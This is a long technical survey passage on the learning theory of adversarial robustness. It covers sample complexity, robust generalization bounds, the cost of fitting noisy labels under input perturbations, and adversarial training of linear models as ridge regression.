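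$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r} y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle = y\langle w,x\rangle-r\|w\|_1,$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attack subtracts the same penalty from every example, and this penalty depends on w.

The penalty gives the class another way to correlate with random signs. The sum of n random signs has a typical size of √n, so one sign usually outnumbers the other slightly. If there are more minus signs, a classifier with a large penalty correlates with them. This adds at most about r/√n times the largest possible ‖w‖₁. If the class contains all w of Euclidean length at most W, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d. Yin and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant c:

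$$\max\!\Big\{\mathrm{Rad},\ c\,rW\sqrt{\tfrac dn}\Big\}\ \le\ \mathrm{Rad}_{\text{robust}}\ \le\ \mathrm{Rad}+rW\sqrt{\tfrac dn}.$$

Here Rad is the complexity of the scores without an attack. If the class limits ‖w‖₁ instead of the Euclidean length of w, the factor √d disappears. In Yin and colleagues' MNIST experiments, penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values reduced the gap between training and test error under attack.

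The factor √d can be misleading because the ordinary complexity, which is about W/√n times the typical Euclidean length of an input, may contain it too. If all 784 coordinates are +1 or −1, this length is 28, while r√d is 2.8 at r = 0.1, so the attack adds only about a tenth to the complexity. If only eight are nonzero, the input length is also about 2.8, and the attack can roughly double the complexity. The factor also depends on the norm of the attack. An ℓ2 adversary lowers the score by r‖w‖₂, which is at most rW, so there is no dimension factor. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) shows when the factor appears for general ℓp attacks.

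For neural networks whose layer norms have a bounded product, Yin and colleagues prove that the robust Rademacher complexity is at least of order r√(d/n). However, Rademacher complexity tracks the largest gap between training and test error for any function in the class, and training may well find a function with a smaller gap.

### A problem where robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues avoid this limitation by asking how much data any learner would need. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ in each coordinate, where θ is an unknown d-dimensional vector with norm √d. Even when τ is as large as a small constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for ordinary accuracy if the learner uses w = yx as its weights.

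Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and τ = 5. With weights from one example, the score y⟨w, x⟩ of a fresh input averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the error is well under 0.1%. But most of w is noise. Its absolute weights sum to about 40,700, so an ℓ∞ attack with r = 0.25 lowers every score by about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong on about half of all inputs. Averaging yx over five examples reduces the noise in w, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 4,900 and the robust error falls below 0.01%.

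In general, Schmidt and colleagues prove that order r²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1% when r is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also prove that every learning algorithm needs at least order r²√d/log d examples if the coordinates of θ are random draws from a standard Gaussian. The lower bound holds because, when n is small compared with τ², the best estimate of each coordinate from n examples has a typical size of only √n/τ. If all these estimates are smaller than r, the adversary can subtract the estimated vector from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Given the training data, the two classes then look identical, so no classifier, however large, can beat chance.

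Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small for standard networks to learn robustly, but the Gaussian model doesn't establish this. In the model, robust learning can require more data than standard learning by a factor that grows with dimension, roughly as r²√d. With d = 3,072 and r = 0.25, r²√d is about 3.5, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Real images would need some other source of difficulty for this factor to matter.

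The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. In a second model, the coordinates are +1 or −1, and each agrees with a hidden pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, on the order of r²d/log d. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding such a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

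### Zero robust training error without robust generalization

For linear classifiers, minimizing the robust training error works once n is large compared with d. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and colleagues (2018) that attacks don't raise the VC dimension of linear classifiers, so uniform convergence holds at that sample size. Without an adversary, minimizing the training error works exactly when a class has a finite VC dimension, so one might expect minimizing the robust training error to work for every such class too.

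*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that this expectation is wrong even for a class of VC dimension 1. Its example uses 3n points whose perturbation balls don't overlap. The class contains one classifier for every choice of n of these points. That classifier outputs −1 at a single point inside each of the n chosen balls and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point. For n = 10, the class has about 30 million classifiers, and each ball contains about 10 million points where some classifier outputs −1.

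The classifiers have VC dimension 1 because no two of them output −1 at the same place. Shattering two points would require one classifier that labels both −1 and another that labels only one of them −1, so both would output −1 at the same point. But the robust loss class has VC dimension at least n, because for any subset of n of the points, some classifier outputs −1 somewhere in the ball around each point in the subset and nowhere in the balls around the others.

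The target is a classifier chosen at random from the class, and the data are spread evenly over the 2n points where it has no weak spot, all labeled +1. The target therefore has zero robust test error. A learner with n examples sees at most n of the 2n points. It can find a classifier in the class with no weak spots around those points, which gives zero robust training error, but that classifier has n weak spots around unseen points. At least half of the unseen points belong to the data distribution, and the learner can't tell which ones. On average, at least n/2 of the weak spots therefore lie around points in the distribution, so the expected robust test error is at least (n/2)/(2n) = 1/4, even though the ordinary test error is zero.

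The same calculation applies to every proper rule, meaning one that must output a member of the class. Montasser and colleagues then combine one such construction for each n into a single class, still of VC dimension 1. For any proper rule and any sample size, there is a distribution on which the rule has robust test error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, so no sample size is enough for all distributions. On any one of these distributions, though, the learner would eventually see every point and succeed.

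The classifiers are artificial because they make errors at isolated points, which no continuous network could do. The construction also needs a very large number of possible attacks. If the adversary has only k options per input, robust training error carries over, and the number of examples needed for a robust test error of α is about v·log(k)/α, where v is the VC dimension. For 8-bit MNIST images and r = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels can take up to 51 values, so k can be as large as 51^784. Its logarithm is about 3,100, so even a finite set of attacks can multiply the number of examples the guarantee requires by thousands.

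### Rules that combine classifiers

In this example, the constant classifier +1 would be perfectly robust, but it isn't in the class. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from one of the constructions is also perfectly robust, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. Montasser and colleagues prove that for any attack and any class of finite VC dimension, some rule based on voting learns robustly. The rule is improper, meaning that it may output functions outside the class.

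The rule minimizes the robust training error on many small subsets of the data, each with a number of examples proportional to v. It then uses boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong. At every attacked version of every training point, more than half of the resulting classifiers are correct. Finally, the rule reduces the collection to about v\* classifiers, where v\*, the dual VC dimension, is the largest number of classifiers for which every pattern of votes occurs at some input.

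The vote generalizes because it depends on few examples. About v·v\* training examples determine the whole vote, and it is also robustly correct on the rest, which therefore serve almost as a fresh test set. The number of examples needed is, up to logarithms,

$$n\ \approx\ \frac{v\,v^*}{\alpha}.$$

For linear classifiers, v\* is proportional to v, but in general it can be almost 2^(v+1). When v\* is that large, the bound is about two million examples for v = 10 and α = 0.01.

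Later work has removed the need for most of these extra training examples. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) obtains a number linear in v for an easier problem, in which the learner competes with classifiers that withstand a slightly larger attack. The learner's output is also close to a member of the class. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (August 2026) reduced the number to order v/α for the original problem. Bagging trains classifiers on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote, and about v\* classifiers are enough. In the example above, v/α is 1,000. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) argues that robust learning needs its own ideas because the proper rules fail.

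A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning, but not necessary. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers can be robust, so one example is enough even when the class contains every function. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) defines a different dimension that is finite exactly when robust learning is possible. It also proves that adversarial training is limited because it uses only the perturbations of the training points.

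The example has infinitely many groups of three points. In each group, the upper point has the label +1, the lower point has the label −1, and the adversary can move exactly one of them to the middle point, where the class allows any label. A learner that knows which point the adversary can move in every group can label each middle point correctly without any data. If it knows this only for the training points, it has to guess for the other groups, and for any sample size there is a case where its expected robust error is at least 1/6. The example is a weaker objection to adversarial training in practice, because the attack is usually the same ball around every input and the learner knows its shape.

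The bounds based on v don't help much with overparameterized models. If a family of networks can fit any labels on the n training points, its VC dimension v is at least n, so v/α exceeds n. A useful guarantee has to restrict the functions in some other way, and smoothness is an obvious candidate.

### A generalization bound for smooth functions

Bubeck and Sellke restate their law of robustness as a uniform convergence bound. Suppose that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and that every function in a family with p bounded parameters has Lipschitz constant at most L. For a bounded loss that changes at a bounded rate with the prediction, ignoring constants and logarithms, all functions in the family satisfy

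$$|\text{test error}-\text{training error}|\ \lesssim\ \max\!\left\{\frac1{\sqrt n},\ L\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}\right\}.$$

With n = 60,000, d = 784, L = 1 and p = 1,000,000 parameters, the right side of the bound is about 0.15, so the bound can be informative even when p is much larger than n. This is possible because, under isoperimetry, a smooth function is nearly constant on typical inputs and so can't correlate much with random signs.

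This bound applies to ordinary errors, but a lemma in *Does Order Matter* makes it possible to extend it to robust errors. For a function f, let f⁺(x) be its largest value within distance r of x and f⁻(x) its smallest. Both have Lipschitz constant at most L if f does. The robust squared loss of f at (x, y) is the larger of (f⁺(x) − y)² and (f⁻(x) − y)². The complexity of a class of such maxima is at most the sum of the complexities of the two classes of squared losses. Replacing each f with f⁺ and f⁻ leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so Bubeck and Sellke's argument applies to both families. The robust generalization gap therefore has the same upper bound, with a larger constant.

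For smooth functions with far fewer than nd/L² parameters, low robust training error carries over to unseen inputs when the data satisfy isoperimetry. Such functions may fit clean labels, but they can't fit noisy labels much below the noise level. As noted earlier, fitting noisy labels ε below that level leaves a gap of at least ε between training and test error. A uniform bound over the whole class would have to allow for this gap, so it can't show that a model generalizes well after fitting the noise. The bound stops being informative at about nd parameters, where a smooth fit to noisy labels becomes possible.

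### A robust gap that consists of label noise

*Does Order Matter* approaches the open problem from the other side, with the lower bound on the gap mentioned earlier for exact fits. In its general form, it covers any function with Lipschitz constant L:

$$\text{robust generalization gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\text{training error}}+Lr\big)^2.$$

The right side is at most σ², the error that label noise adds to every predictor at test time. If σ² = 0.25 and the training error is 0.10, the lower bound on the gap is 0.15 without an attack. It falls to about 0.08 at Lr = 0.1 and is negative for Lr ≥ 0.19.

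This bound gets weaker as the attack gets stronger, whereas a bound that explains fragility should do the opposite. It measures how much noise the model has fitted, minus an allowance for the attack. With clean labels, σ² is zero and the bound gives no information, however the model performs under attack on new inputs. Explaining a failure of robust generalization would require a lower bound on how far the robust test error exceeds σ².

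*Does Order Matter* combines this inequality with upper bounds on complexity. For the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, it proves that an attack at most doubles the bound on the complexity of the squared loss. The class already contains f⁺ and f⁻ for each of its members, so taking the worst case over a ball adds little. The paper concludes that L must grow at least like n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues had found for ordinary training error. This growth is again negligible for images.

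It then restricts the class to functions whose robust loss is small on average, and finds a lower bound on L that depends on r. The paper takes this as a sign that perturbations matter among the functions that training might reach, but the formula doesn't support that reading. For an exact fit with σ² = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the bound on L can't exceed σ/r = 5, however large n is. Setting r = 0 in the same formula gives a stronger bound for the same functions, and that bound grows with n. The Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on the attack, so the r = 0 bound also holds when r = 0.1. The dependence on r comes from the allowance in the original inequality. These bounds also don't include the number of parameters p, so they don't show how p affects robust generalization.

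### Average distance to the decision boundary

von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with a quantity that makes sense for any classifier, including a discontinuous one. Class stability, S, is the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. For a finite family of N classifiers that all have stability of at least S, they bound the ordinary generalization gap by order

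$$\max\!\left\{\frac1{\sqrt n},\ \frac1S\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{nd}},\ e^{-dS^2/(8c)}\right\},$$

where c is the constant in the isoperimetry condition. The result assumes that log N is at least n, along with some regularity of the classifiers. In a network with 32-bit weights, log N is at most about 22p, so it plays the part of p. If a classifier's training error is well below the best test error in the family, constant stability therefore requires on the order of nd parameters. For families with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues prove similar results with the average of |f(x)|/L in place of S.

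These theorems assume robustness and draw a conclusion about ordinary test error. They don't bound the error on shifted inputs, and an average distance from the boundary generally wouldn't be enough to do so. If half of the inputs are 0.01 from the boundary and the other half 0.99, the average is 0.5, but an attack with r = 0.05 can change half of the predictions.

Under isoperimetry, though, such a split is impossible. The distance to the boundary is a smooth function of the input, so it is close to S for nearly all inputs. If r is well below S, only a tiny fraction of inputs are within r of the boundary, and the robust test error is almost the same as the ordinary test error. The assumptions therefore yield a bound on robust test error.

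They also restrict what the classifier can do. The signed distance, which is positive where the prediction is +1 and negative where it is −1, is also smooth, so it too is nearly constant. With d = 784, c = 1 and S = 0.3, fewer than one in ten million fresh inputs get a different label from the rest. The classifier can still fit noisy labels by surrounding individual training points with small regions of the other class, much like the bumps. But if a classifier divides the inputs into two equal halves, its stability is at most of order 1/√d. At that level, the theorem requires at most order n parameters, without the extra factor of d.

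The problem is less severe if the data form several clusters that each satisfy isoperimetry. A stable classifier can then give different clusters different labels, so it can be accurate if each cluster contains mostly one class. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to this case. Whether images have this structure is an empirical question.

Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated each input's distance to the decision boundary by increasing the size of an attack until the prediction changed. The average distance rose with width, as did ordinary test accuracy, and then levelled off. But the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The distance measures how hard it is to change a prediction, whether or not it was right, so the wider networks' wrong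 predictions may also have become harder to change.

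## What fitting noisy labels costs on unseen inputs

Uniform convergence can't be used to prove that a model generalizes well after fitting noisy labels, but we do know that the model is wrong at every mislabeled training point it fits. A new input almost never lands exactly on one of these points, so they barely change the ordinary test error. But an adversary can move any input within distance r of such a point onto it.

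A classifier that follows the true rule everywhere except at the mislabelled training points, where it gives the wrong label, has zero ordinary test error. But a perturbation of size up to r can move a nearby input onto one of those points and cause an error. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 5% of the training labels are wrong, and r = 0.01, each mislabelled point makes an interval of length 0.02 vulnerable. With n = 100, there are about five mislabelled points, which make about 10% of fresh inputs vulnerable. The share rises to about 64% with n = 1,000 and to nearly all inputs with n = 10,000.

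### Mislabelled training points in classification

In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved a general version of this for classifiers that interpolate noisy labels while their ordinary error approaches the best possible. They assume that the inputs fill a bounded region and that every input has some chance of a wrong label. As the training set grows, the probability that the classifier disagrees with the best possible one on a random input shrinks to zero. But for any distance, however small, a large enough training set puts every input within that distance of one where the two disagree. The proof covers the region with finitely many small balls, each of which eventually contains a mislabelled training point. This would explain why random changes to an image rarely fool a network while a targeted search usually succeeds. *Fit without fear* (2021) calls the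 small wrong regions adversarial "raisins", but adds that several effects probably combine to produce adversarial examples.

The theorem doesn't say how large n must be. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, gave a sample size for data that concentrate in a limited number of balls, each containing a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, then removed both conditions. Choose any bounded region that contains a share q of the inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover it. If a random share η of the labels is flipped, then with probability at least 95%, every classifier that fits all the labels satisfies

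$$n\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{q\,\eta}\,\log(40N)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{robust test error}\ \ge\ \frac q4.$$

Two points in the same ball of radius r/2 are at most r apart, so one mislabelled training point makes every input of its true class in that ball vulnerable to attack. Balls with very little probability may contain no training points, but the proof can exclude them and still cover at least half of the total probability. In the one-dimensional example, N is 100 and the theorem requires about 133,000 examples to guarantee an error of 25%. About 300 are enough on average in this example, but the theorem requires more because it has to hold for every distribution.

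Sanyal and colleagues also tested the mechanism on networks, using a toy problem. They made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They flipped some labels and attacked the trained networks with r of about 0.25. When the pixel noise had variance 0.1, the network couldn't distinguish the flipped examples from the others, so it didn't fit them, and its error stayed low even under attack. At variance 0.3, the network began to fit flipped labels, and its error under attack rose rapidly while its ordinary test error stayed very low. Most successful attacks ended up close to mislabelled training points in the network's internal representation.

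On the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, adding wrong labels again raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary test error. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training avoids this by not fitting label noise, but their MNIST results support only the weaker claim that it fits less of the noise. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one missed 997, of which 994 were mislabelled. With 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels would be wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them. They also report that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

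### The best any close fit can do

These results show that fitting noisy labels closely does some damage. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, January 2026) measures how much damage is unavoidable. As in their earlier work, the inputs are spread fairly evenly over the unit cube and the true function f\* has smoothness β. The labels are y = f\*(x) + z, where z is Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the error is again A, the worst-case squared error against f\*.

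The paper considers every method whose fitted function is within a tolerance t of every training label:

$$|f(x_i)-y_i|\le t\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n.$$

An exact fit has t = 0. Apart from this condition, the function can be anything, including a network of any size. The smallest A that such a method can guarantee over all f\* of smoothness β is, up to constant factors,

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}+\int_{[0,1]^d}\mathbb{E}\max_{i:\ \|x_i-x\|\le r}\big(|z_i|-t\big)_+^2\,dx.$$

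The first two terms are the rate that Peng and Yang had already proved for methods without the fitting condition. The fitting condition adds the third term. For each input x, this term uses the largest noise among the training points within distance r, minus the tolerance. The subscript + replaces negative values with zero, and an input with no training point within distance r contributes nothing.

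No method can avoid the third term. Suppose f\* is zero everywhere, so the labels are pure noise. A function that fits the label z_i to within t then has absolute value at least |z_i| − t at x_i, and the adversary can move x to whichever training point in reach has the largest |z_i|. The argument changes little for other smooth f\*, because f\*(x_i) is close to f\*(x) when x_i is close to x.

A simple construction shows that fitting noisy labels need not increase the error on unseen inputs any further. It takes a good estimate that doesn't fit the noise and changes its value only at the training points, just enough to come within t of each label. These changes affect only single points, so the ordinary test error stays the same. This is an extreme case of benign overfitting. Continuous or even smooth spikes around the training points achieve the same rate if they are narrow enough. For β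 = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the required width is about 0.001, ignoring constants. A spike of height 0.5 and width 0.001 has a slope of about 500, so these functions have very large Lipschitz constants.

### From a loose fit to a close one

The tolerance t determines how much of the noise the function has to reproduce. The largest of n Gaussian noise values is typically about σ√(2 log n), or 4.3σ for n = 10,000. If t is a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n), the third term is no larger than the second, and fitting doesn't worsen the rate. For β = 1 and d = 2, t = 5.3σ is enough at this sample size. This hardly counts as interpolation, though, because the true function almost always meets that tolerance without fitting any noise.

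A tolerance that grows more slowly than √(log n) is not enough unless r is extremely small. With such a tolerance, the third term shrinks more slowly than any power of n once r reaches order n^(−1/d).

For a close fit, with t at most a fixed fraction of σ, the third term depends on nr^d, which is proportional to the expected number of training points in a perturbation ball. When nr^d is small, most balls contain no training points, and the third term is of order nr^d, as is the probability that a ball contains one. When r reaches order n^(−1/d), a typical ball contains at least one training point, and the error no longer converges to zero. If nr^d exceeds a constant times log n, the error grows like log(nr^d) and eventually exceeds the error of predicting zero everywhere, which stays bounded because f\* is bounded.

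For example, suppose the inputs are distributed uniformly over the unit square, with n = 10,000 and r = 0.01 in the maximum norm. The ball around an input away from the edges is a square of side 0.02 and area 0.0004, so it contains four training points on average. The chance that it contains none is about e^(−4), or 2%. For an exact fit, the expected largest squared noise in the ball is about 2.3σ², which is 0.58 when σ² = 0.25. The first two terms add up to only 0.0101 for β = 1, ignoring constants.

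Even a much smaller attack, with r = 0.001, makes the term nr² equal to 0.01, which is as large as the error of estimating f\* from 10,000 noisy labels. For a method that doesn't fit the noise, an attack adds this much error only when r reaches 0.1.

### Why more data makes it worse

If r stays at 0.01 and n grows, more training points fall in the same ball. The table shows the effect on an exact fit, again for inputs away from the edges.

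| n | Training points in reach, on average | Inputs with at least one in reach | Expected largest squared noise | Estimation error without an attack, n^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.04σ² | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.37σ² | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 98% | 2.3σ² | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 40 | nearly all | 6.1σ² | 0.003 |

An estimator that averages nearby labels uses extra data to cancel the noise. An exact fit has to reproduce every label, so extra data puts more noisy labels within the adversary's reach, and the adversary can choose the worst of them. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Without an attack, both methods can improve at the same rate, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the problem. Peng and Yang also point out that more dimensions can help, because the points are then farther apart. With n = 10,000, the critical radius n^(−1/d) is 0.01 in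 two dimensions and 0.1 in four.

Their simulations show the same pattern. In one, f\*(x) = x³ − x, the inputs are uniform between −2 and 2, the noise variance is 0.5, and n = 80. They compared six methods over 100 repetitions and report the median errors against f\*:

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, which averages out noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.91 of every label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
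| The same, moved to within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel (exact fit) | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour (exact fit) | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer ReLU network with the smallest weights (exact fit) | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The singular kernel gives a training point unlimited weight at its own location, so the fitted curve passes through every label but returns quickly to the local average. Without an attack, the curve is nearly as accurate as the ordinary local polynomial. At r = 0.05, an attack can move an input to about two training points, and the expected largest squared noise among them is about 0.73. The median error of the singular-kernel method rose by the same amount, although the slope of f\* must account for part of the increase. The network was already inaccurate without an attack, so spikes at the training points do not explain all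 of its error.

With f\*(x) = x + cos(3x) and r = 0.1, increasing n from 80 to 300 lowered the local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel method's error from 1.233 to 2.246. The expected largest squared noise in reach is about 1.2 at n = 80 and 2.2 at n = 300, so fitting this noise accounts for nearly all of the singular-kernel method's error.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars in the Auto MPG dataset, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the network had about 166,000 parameters. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the median test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under an attack of r = 0.1, or a tenth of each input's range, it rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The last figure has a standard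 error of 1.213, so the size of the increase is quite uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show whether the increase came from spikes at noisy labels or from the fitted function becoming steeper in general. With all seven predictors, the attack added relatively less error late in training, as the theory suggests for higher dimensions, but the added predictors also carry information about fuel economy.

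### Crowded and well-spaced training points

Peng and Yang's rates hold d fixed and let n grow, so every ball eventually contains many training points. In the examples behind the law of robustness, n is far too small for this to happen. On the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a fresh input almost never lies within distance 1 of any of 10,000 training points. Fitting noise can then be harmless even under adversarial perturbations. For example, one can start with a smooth true function f\* and add a bump of radius 1/2 at each training point, with a height equal to the noise in that point's label. The resulting function fits every noisy label and, if the noise is bounded, is still smooth. It equals f\* throughout the ball of radius 1/2 around nearly every fresh input. This construction requires knowing f\*, which a learner would have to estimate.

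Paleka and Sanyal prove a similar result for classification. They draw n = 1.01^d points from the sphere, about 21,000 for d = 1,000, and flip any share of the labels. Some classifier fits all the resulting labels, yet its robust test error tends to zero as d grows, for any r below 1/4. In their example, nearly all inputs have the same true label, because the boundary between the classes lies far from typical points. The example still rules out a general theorem that label noise makes every interpolating classifier fragile when n is only polynomial in d.

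Image datasets seem well spaced at the usual attack sizes, which are too small to move a CIFAR-10 or MNIST test image onto a training image with a different label. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between test and training images using the labels in the datasets, so a training image of a cat labelled "dog" counts as differently labelled from a test image of a cat. The adversary therefore can't move a test image onto any training image whose label would be wrong for that test image. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* that the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image of another class is 0.331 for CIFAR-10 and 0.958 for MNIST, out of a possible 1.

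The answer probably doesn't change if images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixels, even though this would bring the points closer together. If the 60,000 MNIST images filled a ten-dimensional unit cube evenly, a ball of radius 0.1 would still contain only about 0.006 of them on average. Paleka and Sanyal argue from experiments instead. In the CIFAR-10 results of Sanyal and colleagues, one network had an error under attack of about 80% both with 70% label noise and r = 0.001 and with 10% label noise and r = 0.004. If crowding alone explained this, a fourfold increase in r would have to make up for a sevenfold drop in noise. In k dimensions, that means 4^k = 7, so k would be about 1.4, which is implausibly low for CIFAR-10.

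Label noise makes real networks more fragile than crowding can explain. The likely reason is that a network that fits a mislabelled point also changes its prediction over a much larger region around it. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with inputs on a line in the plane. They compare a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled points with one that is also wrong in a wide strip just above the line, where no data lie. Both have the same ordinary test error, but an adversary can push inputs slightly off the line and into the second classifier's strip, so a few mislabelled points can expose a large share of all inputs. They conjecture that in two-layer networks the errors spread widely enough for fragility to set in at a sample size polynomial in d and the number of neurons.

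### Which labels are wrong

The damage also depends on which training points have the wrong labels. Suppose half of all inputs belong to 10 common groups and the other half to 100,000 rare ones, and an adversary can move an input anywhere within its group but not out of it. With 1,000 training examples and 5% of the labels flipped at random, about nine of the ten common groups contain a mislabelled example, which exposes about 46% of all inputs to attack. If the same number of wrong labels occurs only in rare groups, at most 50 of those groups are exposed, and they contain 0.025% of all inputs. This simplifies an example by Paleka and Sanyal, who argue that people are more likely to mislabel unusual images.

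They tested this with versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that human annotators had relabelled, with about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong, respectively. Networks that fitted the human errors were more robust than networks that fitted the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10, they were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled also tended to be ones that a network gets wrong unless it trains on them, as one would expect of unusual images. Experiments with random label noise therefore probably overstate how much ordinary labelling mistakes reduce robustness.

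Random label errors are close to the worst case for robustness. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random flips make at least half as many inputs vulnerable to attack as the most harmful choice of the same share of labels, if the random flips are given twice the attack radius and a training set larger by roughly a logarithmic factor. The result leaves out inputs that are vulnerable only because they lie near the true boundary between classes.

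### Does this apply to all deep networks?

Peng and Yang conclude that overparameterized deep networks that interpolate their training data are "fundamentally incapable" of robustness against such attacks, whatever their architecture. Within their setting, the architecture makes no difference. If a network's average squared training error is at most a constant times σ²/n, then the network fits every label to within a fixed multiple of σ, and the lower bound for close fits applies when that multiple is small enough.

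The conclusion doesn't extend to deep networks in general. With clean labels there is no noise to fit, and the third term disappears. A network that stops training early may not meet the condition. And for d = 784 and r = 0.1, the factor r^d is 10^(−784), so the third term is negligible for any dataset that could exist. The rate for d = 784 is a poor guide to images anyway. With β = 1 and n = 60,000, the second term is

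$$n^{-2/(2+d)}=60{,}000^{-2/786}\approx 0.97,$$

which means that more data would hardly help any method, even without an adversary. Networks classify MNIST images well, so the true rule for images must have much more structure than smoothness alone. For problems with a few inputs and many noisy measurements, such as predicting fuel economy from weight and horsepower, the theory gives a good reason not to fit the labels closely. For images, the cost of fitting noise depends on how far a network's wrong prediction extends around each mislabelled point, and the requirement to fit the labels doesn't determine that.

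## Robust test error as the model grows: linear and random features models

How far a wrong prediction extends around a training point depends on how steep the fitted function is there, and this steepness is hard to calculate for a deep network. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so we can compute its robust test error exactly and see how it changes with the number of parameters. A similar calculation works for random features models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer.

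### The worst loss of a linear model

A linear model f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩ has one weight per input coordinate, so p = d. Let e = y − ⟨θ, x⟩ be its error on an example. Changing the input by δ changes the error by −⟨θ, δ⟩. If δ has Euclidean length at most r, this is at most r‖θ‖ in size, and the adversary reaches that maximum by moving along θ or directly against it. One of these two moves makes the error larger, so

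$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\big(y-\langle\theta,x+\delta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|e|+r\|\theta\|\big)^2.$$

The Lipschitz constant of the model is ‖θ‖. For a general smooth function, |e| + Lr is only an upper bound on the attacked error, but for a linear model the attacked error equals this bound at every input.

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, average this loss for Gaussian inputs and noise. The error e is then Gaussian too, with a variance E equal to the ordinary test error, and |e| has an average of √(2E/π). This gives

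$$\text{robust test error}=E+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;r\|\theta\|\sqrt E+r^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

If the true weights are θ\* and the input coordinates are independent with variance 1, E is σ² + ‖θ − θ\*‖².

For example, suppose ‖θ\*‖ = 1, σ² = 1 and r = 0.5, a case that Javanmard and colleagues plot. The true weights have an ordinary error of 1 and a robust error of 2.05, which is slightly worse than the robust error of 2 from predicting zero for every input. The linear predictor with the lowest robust error multiplies the true weights by 0.52, which lowers the robust error to 1.76 but raises the ordinary error to 1.23. Javanmard and colleagues call this a fundamental tradeoff because no amount of data removes it.

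The tradeoff depends on how one scores the attack. The adversary changes the true value ⟨θ\*, x⟩ as well as the prediction when it moves x along θ\*, but the loss still compares the prediction with the old label. The loss therefore penalizes even a model that predicts the new true value exactly.

### Adversarial training as ridge regression

On n examples, adversarial training minimizes the average of (|e_i| + r‖θ‖)². Expanding the square gives the term r²‖θ‖², which is also the penalty in ridge regression, a method that minimizes the squared error plus λ‖θ‖² for a chosen λ. The cross term 2r‖θ‖|e_i| adds to the penalty when the errors are large. Setting the gradient of the Gaussian formula to zero shows that the best θ solves a ridge problem with

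$$\lambda=\frac{r^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;rA}{1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;r/A},\qquad A=\frac{\sqrt E}{\|\theta\|}.$$

In the example, A is about 2.1 and λ is about 0.93, so dividing the true weights by 1 + λ gives the factor of 0.52. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, finds the same connection during training. With Gaussian inputs and a fresh example at each step, adversarial least squares behaves like ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty that changes with the ratio of error to norm. If training converges, it converges to the solution of a ridge problem.

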